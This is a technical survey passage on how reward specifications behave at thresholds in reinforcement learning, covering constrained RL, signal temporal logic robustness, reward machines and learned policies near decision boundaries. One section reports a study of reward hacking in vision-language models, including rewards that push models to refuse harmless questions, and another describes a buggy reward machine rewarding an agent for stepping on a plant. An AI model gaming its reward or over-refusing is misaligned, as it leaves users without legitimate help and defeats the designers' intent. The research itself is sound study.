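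Memory can help when the goal is a long-run average instead of a discounted total. In an example from *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision* (2020), a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state earns an average of either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some whole number i, while a policy that also uses its history reaches the best average, 1. Similarly, the car could halve its distance from 30 every minute, which would give it a long-run average of exactly 2.50, though its discounted total would still fall short of 250.

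A computer can represent only finitely many speeds, so there is always a best one. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, the largest number below 30 is about 29.999998. Driving at this speed is a poor choice, but without noise, nothing in the reward leads an optimizer to stop earlier. The total rises by a constant 0.05 per unit of speed as the speed approaches 30, and the reward just below the threshold doesn't indicate the drop above it.

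Noise during training supplies a reason to keep a distance. Suppose the policy picks a target speed m and the actual speed at each step varies around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected reward per step is

2Φ((30 − m)/σ) − 1 + 0.05m,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The table gives the target that maximizes this reward for three noise levels, and what happens if the car later runs with σ = 1.

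| σ in training | Best target speed | Time above 30 in training | Time above 30 with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.65 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 29.68 | 0.07% | 37.5% |
| 0.01 | 29.96 | 0.006% | 48.5% |

The smaller the simulated disturbances, the closer the policy drives to the limit. When real disturbances are larger than simulated ones, a car that almost never exceeded the limit in training exceeds it about half the time. The reward at exactly 30 makes no difference in any row, as the objection predicts. The designer's rule for speeds above 30 causes this problem, so filling the gap would not fix it.

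### Why optimized behaviour gathers at limits

In both versions of the example, the best speed is at or next to the threshold because the bonus rewards higher speeds and the rule limits them. If fuel costs made 22 the most rewarding speed, the car would stay there and the reward at 30 would not matter. A constraint is called binding, or active, when it stops an optimizer from doing something it would otherwise do.

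Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study problems where each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected discounted cost at or below a limit. They assume that states and actions are finite and that at least one policy meets the limit. They prove that if every policy that maximizes reward without regard to cost exceeds the limit, then every policy that earns the most reward among those meeting the limit has an expected discounted cost exactly equal to it.

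The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a policy has reward 10 and cost 20. The best policy without the limit has reward 14 and cost 40. Reward and cost are both linear in occupancy, so a policy whose occupancy is three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second has reward 11 and cost 25. It meets the limit and earns more reward than the first policy, so the first policy is not the best one allowed. The same step works whenever a policy's cost is below the limit.

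The limit in this theorem applies to total cost, but that cost can depend on a speed threshold. Suppose the reward is the speed itself and each step above 30 costs 1, with a limit of 5 on the discounted total. At γ = 0.99 the largest possible total is 100, so the best policy spends 5% of its discounted time at 40 and the other 95% at exactly 30, the fastest speed without a cost. If the designer had specified a cost of 0 below 30 and 1 above it, the cost would be undefined for that 95%. With a default cost of 1 at exactly 30, the car would drive at 29 instead (or, if speed is continuous, as close to 30 as it could get). The limit on the total can have a similar gap. A specification that accepts totals below 5 and rejects totals above 5 doesn't cover a total of exactly 5, which every optimal policy has.

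According to Fan and colleagues, standard training methods often miss these optima and settle well inside the limit, collecting less reward than they could. Their own method, BSPG, splits each network update into two parts. The first raises the reward while leaving the cost unchanged, to a first approximation. The second moves the policy towards the limit from either side, in proportion to its distance from the limit, so it raises the cost of a policy that is safer than required.

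Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on one task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a simulated robot navigates to goals and incurs costs along the way. BSPG collected more reward than two other methods, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two stayed well below it. Fan and colleagues don't claim that the methods would rank the same way on other tasks. Their theorem covers all possible policies, so it applies to a neural network only if the network can represent one that is good enough. Their convergence proofs assume exact gradients, whereas the program they tested estimates them from samples. The results for CRPO and ESPO are evidence that a trained policy doesn't always end up at a limit, even when the optimum is there.

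A policy that learns only from behaviour at the limit can also be unstable. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from a fixed set of recordings, without new trials. Earlier methods of the type it examines label each moment of a recording with the cost still to come and train a network to imitate the action that followed. In use, an engineer enters the cost limit as the starting label. The network should then imitate behaviour whose total cost exactly equals the limit, but few recordings contain such behaviour.

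Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified driving simulator that rewards speed but penalizes speeds over 10. A policy that learned only from drives at 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. Their method, Boundary-to-Region, discards recordings that exceed the cost limit and relabels the rest as if each had started with the full allowance. If the limit is 10 and a recording's total cost is 6, the method adds 4 to all its labels. The network then learns from all the safe recordings, including those that stayed below the limit.

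The new method, Boundary-to-Region, kept the average cost within the limit on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks, but the gain in safety came with lower reward. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks in that set, it had an average reward of 0.42 at a cost of 0.73, where 1 is the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer, an earlier method, had an average reward of 0.54 at a cost of 1.06. Boundary-to-Region's theoretical guarantee assumes that the planned cost already leaves a margin and that prediction errors are too small to use it up. These assumptions can fail in an unfamiliar situation.

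Fan and colleagues push a policy towards the limit, while Su and colleagues give it more examples of staying away from the limit, but the two approaches are compatible. Using the full allowance is best when the policy's cost is known exactly. When the cost estimate has some error, as in the noise table, keeping a margin below the limit is worth losing some reward.

### Exploited rewards on ambiguous questions

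The speed example is a calculation, and neither safe-learning paper studies a missing reward. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reward hacking means a policy gets more reward without doing its task better. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, to decide whether to answer a question about a picture or refuse it as risky. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers used a much larger model from the same family to check each response for hacking, such as refusing a harmless question.

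The study compared clean data, in which every question was clearly harmless or clearly risky, with data that also contained ambiguous questions. It used three main reward functions. The first looked only at whether the model refused, the second also compared the wording with a reference answer, and the third added points for mentioning things in the picture. These are the hacking rates that the paper gives for both kinds of data:

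| Reward | Model size | Clean data | With ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Refusal only | 4 billion | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Reference answer | 2 billion | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Reference answer | 4 billion | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| Reference answer | 8 billion | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Reference answer | 32 billion | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| Picture evidence | 2 billion | 27.7% | 36.7% |

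Every hacking rate is higher on the test that includes ambiguous questions, by 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. The direction is consistent, but the individual differences are less certain. The clean test had 320 questions and the other had 512, so if the two sets were independent, the 5.5-point difference for the smallest model under the first reward would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The differences also understate how much more often the models hacked ambiguous questions, because only 182 of the 512 were ambiguous. If the smallest model hacked the other 330 at its clean-test rate of 42.6%, it must have hacked about 58% of the ambiguous ones under the first reward.

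Yao and colleagues conclude that reward functions have blind spots at decision boundaries. Their case is only partly comparable to a gap at a numerical threshold, because all three of their reward functions have an explicit branch for ambiguous questions. The first deliberately gives +2.0 for refusing such a question and only +0.5 for answering it. The reference responses to the same questions are answers with a short safety note, so the reward favours refusals that the judge is likely to count as hacking. In the terms of section 1, this is a wrong rule, like the typing error that put 300 in place of 30.

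The second reward function is more informative because it agrees with the reference responses, giving −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous question and +0.5 for answering. Hacking still rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points, so something about these questions made the reward easier to exploit even without the built-in conflict. However, a language model sorted the questions into four levels of risk, and the researchers merged the two middle levels to form the "ambiguous" category. The category is therefore a broad region between two clear cases, with no measured value to define it, and is closer to the wet road than to a speed of exactly 30. Some of the extra hacking may just be disagreement between the model that assigned the labels and the one that judged the answers.

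Yao and colleagues did not test a reward function without the ambiguous branch, but its effect can be worked out from their formulas. If the first reward fell through to 0 for these questions, only its minor terms would remain: a penalty of 0.01 per word, a bonus of 0.1 for responses longer than five words, and a penalty for heavy repetition. A careful 50-word answer would get −0.40 and a six-word refusal +0.04. Training would therefore favour refusing every ambiguous question, although no line of the code would specifically reward refusal.

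## Rewards computed from temporal-logic formulas

Some designers describe the task as a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program then computes the reward from the formula, so the designers don't write reward branches by hand. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a requirement such as "always avoid obstacles" concerns a whole run, so a formula expresses it more naturally than a reward for each step. Engineers can also check the finished policy against the formula, independently of the training.

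A formula can also stay valid when the environment changes. In an example from Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, an agent must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a₁ passes through a bad state once and then always reaches the goal. Action a₂ normally goes straight there, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays in it forever. Only a₂ can succeed, so it is the right choice for every p below 1. Suppose the goal is worth +1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ is 0.8. Then a₂ earns more than a₁ if

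0.8(1 − p) − 5pr > 0.8 − r, which simplifies to r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, no positive penalty works because the left side is always negative, and raising the penalty makes a₂ less favourable. The formula "avoid bad states until the goal" favours a₂ in both cases.

### A number for "at least 5 metres"

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for measured quantities that change over time. In STL, "keep at least 5 metres away for 10 seconds" becomes

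G[0,10] (d ≥ 5),

where d is the distance in metres and G means "always". The formula is either true or false for a given run, but a learning agent benefits from knowing how close it came. STL therefore also has a robustness value, ρ. Suppose a sensor measures the distance every two seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
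| d − 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Computing ρ starts with subtracting the 5-metre threshold from each reading. "Always" then takes the minimum of these differences over time. The closest reading was 5.3 metres, so ρ = 0.3 and the car had 30 centimetres to spare. If the closest reading had been 4.8 metres, ρ would have been −0.2. "And" also takes a minimum, "or" and "eventually" take a maximum, and "not" reverses the sign.

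A soundness theorem connects this number to the truth of the formula. In the form given in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), it has two parts:

- if ρ > 0, the run satisfies the formula;
- if ρ < 0, the run violates it.

The theorem does not cover the case ρ = 0. If a programmer copies its two conditions into code, with a reward of +1 for positive ρ and −1 for negative ρ, the code has the same gap as the speed rules.

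### What zero leaves undecided

A car whose closest approach is exactly 5.0 metres satisfies "at least 5" but violates "more than 5". Robustness measures the distance to the threshold, so its value is 5.0 − 5 = 0 for both requirements. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (2024) explicitly gives > and ≥ a single definition.

Researchers resolve the tie in different ways. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) counts a formula as true if ρ ≥ 0. At 5.0, this correctly makes "at least 5" true. But negation reverses the sign of ρ, and −0 is still 0, so "not at least 5" is also true. The convention therefore achieves coverage at the expense of disjointness, as section 1 uses those terms. *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) allows only strict comparisons as building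 blocks. At the threshold, the comparison is false and its negation is true, but both have a robustness value of 0, so the value alone doesn't show which is true.

It is easy to make mistakes at this value. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) gives a formula for "exactly one of two requirements holds":

min(max(ρ₁, ρ₂), −min(ρ₁, ρ₂)).

According to its proof, a result of at least 0 guarantees that exactly one of the two values is non-negative. But if ρ₁ = 2 and ρ₂ = 0, the result is 0 and both values are non-negative. This is true for results strictly above 0, because one value must then be positive and the other negative.

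*Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) excludes some of these cases by assumption. One of its theorems covers only signals that are never true or false at just an isolated instant, so it does not apply to a car that touches the threshold and immediately moves away.

The undecided value is often harmless in training. If the reward is ρ itself, runs with closest distances of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 metres receive rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0.01, so the reward has no jump at the threshold and always increases with distance. The undecided value can matter if the designer rewards something else, such as a short route, and uses the formula as a constraint. As with the speed limit in section 3, the best permitted run may then lie exactly at the threshold, where ρ = 0 and the convention determines whether the run counts as a success.

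### Smoothing moves the threshold

The minimum depends only on the worst reading, so a small change to any other reading has no effect on it. Training methods that follow gradients learn little from such a function, and many use a smooth substitute. The most common is based on the log-sum-exp function:

smin(z₁, …, zₙ) = −(1/β) · ln(e^(−βz₁) + … + e^(−βzₙ)).

The sharpness β determines how closely the smoothed minimum follows the true minimum. Lowering β spreads the gradient over more readings but increases the error. With n ≥ 2 readings, the smoothed minimum is always below the true minimum, by at most ln(n)/β. *ScanSTL* (2026), a software tool for computing robustness, gives the corresponding bound for the maximum, and reversing the signs gives this one. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) shows that log-sum-exp is already close to the best possible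 smoothing, so a different formula would not help much.

With 100 readings and a sharpness of 10, the error can reach ln(100)/10 ≈ 0.46. It is largest when all readings are equal. A car that stays exactly 5.3 metres away throughout has a true margin of 0.3 but a smoothed value of −0.16, so it appears to violate the requirement. A car that dips to 5.1 metres for one reading and otherwise stays 8 metres away has almost no smoothing error:

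| Run | True ρ | Smoothed, β = 10 | Smoothed, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 m throughout | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.25 |
| 5.1 m once, otherwise 8 m | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At the lower sharpness, smoothing reverses the order of the two runs, so training would favour the one that comes closer to the obstacle. The effective threshold for the steady car is 5.46 metres instead of 5. It also depends on the sensor's sampling rate, and would be 5.69 metres with 1,000 readings in the same 10 seconds.

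*STLCG++* (2025) lists another substitute for the minimum alongside log-sum-exp, a weighted average that gives lower readings more weight. An average can't be lower than the smallest reading, so any error makes the behaviour look safer than it is. If a car must keep a distance of at least 5 metres, and it drops to 4.9 once but otherwise stays at 5.2, the true value is −0.1, but the weighted average at a sharpness of 10 is about +0.15.

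*Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization* (2026) uses log-sum-exp for minimums and the weighted average for maximums. Neither approximation exceeds the exact value, so a positive smoothed value proves that the true one is positive. In the problems the paper covers, the smoothed value is strictly below the true one, so a run with a smoothed value of exactly 0 also satisfies the formula. Because of this underestimation, the method rejects some acceptable runs, such as the steady drive at 5.3 metres.

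*STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) states a stronger guarantee, that a negative smoothed value also implies a violation. However, it uses the log-sum-exp formula for the minimum, which gives the steady drive at 5.3 metres a negative value even though the drive does not violate the specification, so that part of the guarantee does not hold.

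The simplest remedy is to use the smoothed value only for training and evaluate policies with the exact value, as *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) does. According to *STLCG++*, it is also common to raise the sharpness during training so that the error shrinks towards the end. Neither method would help if the exact evaluation treated a value of 0 inconsistently.

Smoothing code can also contain its own defaults. *ScanSTL* fills unused array positions with large finite numbers, such as ±10⁹ for "until", to avoid undefined derivatives. This can fail with extreme readings or sharpness settings, so the smooth part of the program has no numerical guarantee that covers all inputs and settings.

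### Reward machines and unlisted events

Researchers often use a reward machine for tasks with several stages. It is a small diagram of states with a reward on each transition. In the coffee example from *Reward Machines*, the machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1. If the agent breaks a decoration in either state, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives no reward.

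By definition, the transition function covers every combination of a state and a set of events. The office example has eight possible events, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sets of events. With two states, that makes 512 cases. Each arrow in the diagram covers many cases with a single condition, such as "office and no decoration".

Suppose the designer forgot the decorations. The result of breaking one while carrying coffee depends on the default:

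| Default for an unlisted event | Next state | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in the same state | u₁ | 0 | the agent can break decorations freely |
| end the episode | terminal | 0 | breaking a decoration counts as failure |
| end the episode and look up the reward by pair of states | terminal | 1 | breaking a decoration counts as delivery |

The first default, which treats transitions missing from a diagram as loops with reward 0, is a common drawing convention. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states it for the diagram of a machine that rewards a car for reaching its destination while obeying traffic rules.

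The last row describes a real bug in a public implementation of the office task. When the code found no matching transition, it returned the terminal state. Because it stored rewards by pair of states, an unmatched event in the last working state earned the reward of 1 meant for a delivery. A user computed the best policy for a task that involved taking mail to the office. The agent picked up the mail, walked three steps and stepped on a plant, which earned the full reward. After the user sent unmatched events to a separate terminal state with no reward, the agent walked nine steps to the office instead. The policy came from exact planning, not a neural network, so the agent stepped on the plant because that was the shortest route to the reward, not because learning had failed. The program gave no error in either version.

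Published reward machines have other defects of this kind. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) had to repair several before using them. Terminal states had no outgoing transitions, which was fixed by adding an absorbing state called HALT. The machines for six tasks in a crafting game were also nondeterministic, with overlapping transitions that let the same events lead to more than one next state.

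A program can avoid both defects by generating the machine from a formula. Alechina and Logan explain in *Lecture 2* that every formula about finite runs has an equivalent deterministic automaton, which converts almost directly into a reward machine. If the automaton is complete, each state has exactly one next state for every input. In the worst case, however, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a person may be unable to check whether the formula meant what the designer intended. Formulas in GLTL, the language of Littman and colleagues, translate into similar machines with an explicit "otherwise" case. The machine moves to an accepting state if a basic condition holds, and otherwise to a rejecting one.

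Even a complete machine needs a rule for runs that stop early. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) distinguishes runs that reach an accepting state, runs that reach a rejecting state and "incomplete" runs that end in neither. An incomplete run, like a robustness value of 0, is not by itself a success or a failure, so someone has to decide how to count it.

Language models can now write these machines. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts the machine and the Python code that detects its events, a second model reviews the draft over several rounds, and a person can correct the result. Averaged over three training runs, agents trained with these rewards came close to the maximum on three difficult grid puzzles with keys and doors, while the comparison methods made no progress. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks,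 larger models wrote correct machines more reliably, as judged by a language model.

A generated machine can still lack a transition for an event that agents seldom meet in training, and its event code can contain an unnoticed numerical threshold. If that code reports "near" below 2 centimetres and "far" above 2 centimetres, the machine receives neither event at exactly 2 centimetres. A solver can search for such omissions before training, as a later section describes.

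### Tasks without a faithful reward

Some formulas cover every case but have no faithful translation into rewards. In a faithful translation, the policy with the highest total reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them in advance.

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards can't guarantee that the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, even for "eventually reach the goal". Discounting makes late success almost worthless. Suppose one action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. Another leads to a waiting state from which the agent reaches the goal with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the first action has a value of about 0.9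 and the second about 0.01. Raising γ to 0.99999 makes the second action slightly better, but if the expected wait were long enough, the first would again have the higher value. The theorem covers every discounted reward machine and even rewards that depend on the entire history.

Averaging the reward over an endless run solves the problem for "eventually" and "always". But Alur and colleagues showed that no single reward machine works in every environment for "again and again, forever", and they left open whether one tailored to each set of states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later translated a broad class of temporal formulas into average rewards while preserving optimal policies.

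Preserving the optimal policy doesn't make the task robust to small errors in the probabilities. Suppose the car must always keep at least 5 metres away, with no time limit. If it keeps its distance with probability 1 at every step, it is certain to succeed. If that probability is even slightly lower, say 0.999999, the car will eventually come too close, so its chance of success is 0. Alur and colleagues describe an environment in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities switches the best action to one that previously had no chance of success. Average rewards have the same weakness.

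With discounted rewards, by contrast, an optimal policy remains nearly optimal if the transition probabilities change slightly. Alur and colleagues use this difference to also prove that no translation of "always" into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with nearly optimal reward has a nearly optimal chance of satisfying the formula. A translation can't depend on the unknown probabilities, so it must produce the same reward for two environments whose probabilities differ only slightly. A policy that is optimal for that reward in one environment would be nearly optimal in the other, but the formula requires different policies. The proof allows the translation to change the environment, provided that each step in the new one uses at most a fixed number of steps in the original. It is not known whether an unlimited number would help.

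More data doesn't solve the problem either, because for any number of samples chosen in advance, there are two environments that need different policies but are very likely to produce identical samples. With 2,001 samples, for example, a difference of 0.00005 in one probability has about a 90% chance of going undetected.

These results concern tasks without a deadline. In the 10-second example with 100 readings, a failure probability of one in a million per reading lowers the chance of success by only about 0.0001. Littman and colleagues set a similar limit on endless tasks in GLTL, where "always" applies for a random number of steps. After each successful step, the requirement continues with probability μ and otherwise ends in success. At μ = 0.9, the same failure probability per step lowers the chance of success to about 0.99999 rather than 0.

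The designer has to choose μ, and a requirement that lasts longer is harder to learn. The requirement lasts 10 steps on average at μ = 0.9 and 10,000 steps at μ = 0.9999. Littman and colleagues bound the effect of an error in the failure probability at 1/(1 − μ)² times the error, which is 100 times the error at μ = 0.9 and 100 million times at μ = 0.9999.

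## What a learned policy does at a threshold

The reward code and the formula matter only during training. Afterwards, the trained policy alone determines the action at a threshold.

### Interpolation across a gap

Suppose a specification for an automatic brake requires a command of 0 when an obstacle is more than 45 metres away and 1, meaning full braking, when it is less than 35 metres away. It doesn't define the command between those distances. If the car spent much time in this gap during training, the default reward influenced its behaviour there. Otherwise, training fitted the network's weights to the states on either side, and the same weights determine the command in the gap. The command could rise evenly as the obstacle gets closer, reaching 0.5 at 40 metres, or it could stay at 0 until 37 metres and then climb steeply. Both networks would follow the two rules exactly. Neither would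 contain a record of the gap in the specification, and a command of 0.5 there would look the same as one the designer had specified.

*XQCfD* (2026), which covers policies that first imitate demonstrations and then learn from rewards, explains that an ordinary network's predictions are undefined away from the demonstrations and can be far from even across actions. The method therefore uses a special final layer that spreads probability evenly across actions in unfamiliar states. With an even spread, an engineer could at least see where the policy had no data.

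Adding a rule to cover a ten-metre gap can change the policy a great deal. If the two rules were "more than 40" and "less than 40", the gap would be a single distance, and a rule for exactly 40 would add almost nothing to the training data unless the sensor rounds to whole metres. A policy can still behave strangely around 40 metres, but mostly for reasons that would also apply if the rules covered every distance.

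### A continuous network cannot jump

A network with continuous activation functions is itself a continuous function, as *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) notes, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1. How fast the output can change depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of input:

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

If the intended command changes by D at the threshold, the network needs a transition band at least D/L wide. For a brake command that goes from 0 to 1 with L = 5 per metre, that is at least 1/5 = 0.2 metres. Within the band the car brakes partially, even though both rules, and any rule for exactly 40, call for either no braking or full braking.

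A car approaching at 20 metres per second crosses 0.2 metres in 0.01 seconds, which is less than one step of a controller that runs 50 times per second. A car moving at 0.5 metres per second takes 20 steps to cross the same distance.

The minimum of 0.2 metres assumes that the output changes at its maximum rate throughout, but smooth curves flatten at both ends. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026), which describes a hand-designed controller for a chemical process, replaces a switch with a logistic curve of steepness α. The curve comes within ε of its final values at a distance of (1/α) · ln((1 − ε)/ε) on each side of the threshold. Its steepest slope is α/4, so a steepest slope of 5 means α = 20. With ε = 0.01, the band from 1% to 99% braking is 2 · ln(99)/20 ≈ 0.46 metres wide, more than twice the minimum.

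### Left, right or straight ahead

Half braking is usually a tolerable compromise between no braking and full braking, but the average of steering left and steering right is straight ahead. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zou, Lyu and colleagues studied a car that must get past an obstacle in the middle of the road. The best route passes the obstacle on the left when the car is in the left half of the road, and on the right when it is in the right half.

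A continuous policy can't follow both routes safely. If every car keeps moving forward until it is level with the obstacle, its sideways position at that moment depends continuously on where it started. If one starting point leads to a position 1 metre to the left of the obstacle's centre and another leads to 1 metre to the right, some starting point in between leads to the centre. Zou and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the two routes form a loop around the obstacle that cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. A continuous policy can avoid the crash by always passing on the same side, but this means longer detours from some starting points. If the possible starting points surround the obstacle and the goal region does not, no continuous policy is safe for every starting point.

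In simulation, the researchers compared their method, MUPO, with SAC and DSAC, which learn continuous policies. In the usual evaluation from random starting points, DSAC earned about as much reward as MUPO and seemed to satisfy the safety constraint. The researchers then started the car 1 centimetre left of the centre line, exactly on it and 1 centimetre right of it. MUPO's steering switched abruptly between left and right, while DSAC's steering changed smoothly and its car violated the constraint.

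Zou and colleagues attribute the earlier good results to the narrow range of failing starting points, which is less than a centimetre wide. If that range were 5 millimetres on a road 2 metres wide, there would be about a 78% chance that 100 random starts would all miss it. They also tested a mobile robot that drove towards a square obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. With MUPO's policy, it got past the obstacle from every position they tried. These runs demonstrate the failure but don't measure how often it would occur in practice.

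The specification in these experiments was complete, because it required the car to avoid the obstacle even from the centre of the road. It left open only whether the car should pass on the left or the right. A continuous network can produce the average of the two, even though the designer allowed only one or the other.

### Ties between actions

MUPO avoids the continuity problem with a network that outputs several steering angles and a probability for each. The car uses the most probable angle, so its steering can jump where two probabilities are equal. Many policies with a fixed list of actions similarly score each action and take the best one, as the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance do. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes the result as a partition of the possible states into regions, each with one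 best action. The regions meet at points when there is a single measured quantity, and along curves or surfaces when there are several.

If the scores are continuous, the top two are equal at the threshold and nearly equal close to it. Suppose the score for braking exceeds the score for coasting by 0.5 for every metre below the 40-metre threshold. If rounding or a little further training changes each score by up to 0.01, the action can flip only where the scores differ by less than 0.02, within 4 centimetres of the threshold. There, a change too small to affect the action elsewhere can switch the car from coasting to full braking.

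When two actions tie for the highest score, the policy needs a rule for choosing between them. In the Python library NumPy, the standard function for finding the largest score returns the first one in the list, so the order in which a programmer happened to list the actions determines what the car does. This is a default like those in reward code. If the specification stated an action for exactly 40 metres, a tester could at least check whether the order is right. The thin region would remain, since any policy that brakes at some distances and coasts at others has to switch somewhere.

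Small differences can also grow without any tie. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how simulated robots moved from two starting states 0.0001 units apart. Under policies trained with three methods, the paths diverged exponentially on four of the harder walking and running tasks. Without control, such differences did not grow. A separation between two runs after a tiny change therefore does not by itself show that the policy has a decision boundary nearby.

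### Commands at their limits

A continuous policy can behave much like one with only two actions if its commands saturate, meaning they sit at the actuator's limits. One reason, according to *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026), is that the quickest way to bring a system to a target is often to apply full force in one direction and then in the other, which control theory calls bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) trained policies that could apply only extreme actions and found them competitive with ordinary ones, although penalties for large actions limited their best performance.

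Optimal control is not the only cause. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* examined a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles, whose commands range from 0 to 1. The policy drew each command from a bell curve and clipped it to this range. The researchers took the states that the trained policy had visited and recalculated the commands with parts of the policy altered:

| Policy | Commands within 5% of a limit |
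|---|---|
| as trained | 89.07% |
| random spread removed | 83.83% |
| bell curve centred at 0.5, spread kept | 77.51% |

Removing the randomness made little difference because 82.12% of the bell curves were centred outside the permitted range. The network had learned commands that the muscles couldn't execute, and clipping turned them into 0 or 1.

Further experiments replaced clipping with smooth squashing and varied the bonus for randomness that many training methods add. When the bonus depended on the spread before squashing, 71.42% of commands were near a limit. The share was 29.76% without a bonus and 18.83% with a bonus calculated after squashing. Each figure combines three training runs, and the task and reward were the same throughout. So a detail of the training method that a specification of the legs' behaviour would hardly mention largely determined how often the policy gave commands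 near a limit.

Clipping can also change what the policy learns. All commands beyond the limit have the same effect, so a training method that computes gradients through the action gets a zero gradient there. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) favours smooth squashing because its gradient is never exactly zero. The gradient can still be very small. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), 46.4% of the samples from one trained policy fell where the slope of the squashing curve was below 0.05, compared with 1 at its centre.

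In the bell-curve calculation in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, the best action is about −0.96, just inside the limit of −1. Clipped actions land at exactly −1, where the reward formula gives 0.28 instead of 1.01. The average reward was 0.383 for the wider of the two fitted curves and 0.703 for the narrower one, but this difference comes more from the curves' spread than from clipping.

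Saturation narrows the transition band at a threshold. If the network's raw output rises by 50 per metre and the software clips it to between 0 and 1, the brake goes from off to full within 2 centimetres, so in practice it works like a switch.

### Chattering, hysteresis and margins

A policy that switches at a threshold can keep switching back and forth from one step to the next, which engineers call chattering. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor flying along the centre line of a narrow gate. Its controller may alternate between maximum and minimum thrust because it can change its command only at fixed intervals and overshoots the line each time. The proposed remedy is to add the midpoint between the two extremes as a third option.

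Measurement noise can cause chattering even with a fast controller. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and chooses among five steering commands to avoid an obstacle. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to its measured sideways position. The vehicle passed the obstacle on one side when it started at 0.15 and on the other when it started at −0.15, but it crashed when it started at 0. Whenever it was slightly to the left, a noisy reading could place it on the right, so its left and right steering commands largely cancelled out. In a second task, a policy had to move a point around a circle to a target. With the same amount of noise, the point got stuck when it started directly opposite the target.

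Each wrong turn does little harm by itself because left and right are almost equally good at the centre. If training computes a score without noise, that score is based on correct readings from the next step on, so it doesn't include the harm from a long series of wrong turns.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching on and off. The car could start braking when its reading falls below 39 metres and stop braking only when it rises above 41. If noise shifts the reading by up to 0.5 metres either way, the readings of a stationary car span at most 1 metre, so they can't cross both thresholds. In general, if noise can shift the reading by up to n in either direction, the thresholds must be more than 2n apart. De Priester and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the overlap (the range between the thresholds) must exceed the magnitude of the noise.

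Their own method first trains a single policy and finds the points from which it moves in opposite directions. It then divides the states into two overlapping regions and trains a policy for each. On the circle, the regions overlap by about 47 degrees. The controller stores which policy is active and switches only when the reading leaves that policy's region. With the same noise, the point no longer got stuck and the vehicle no longer crashed. Neither policy has to learn an abrupt change, so the method also avoids the continuity problem.

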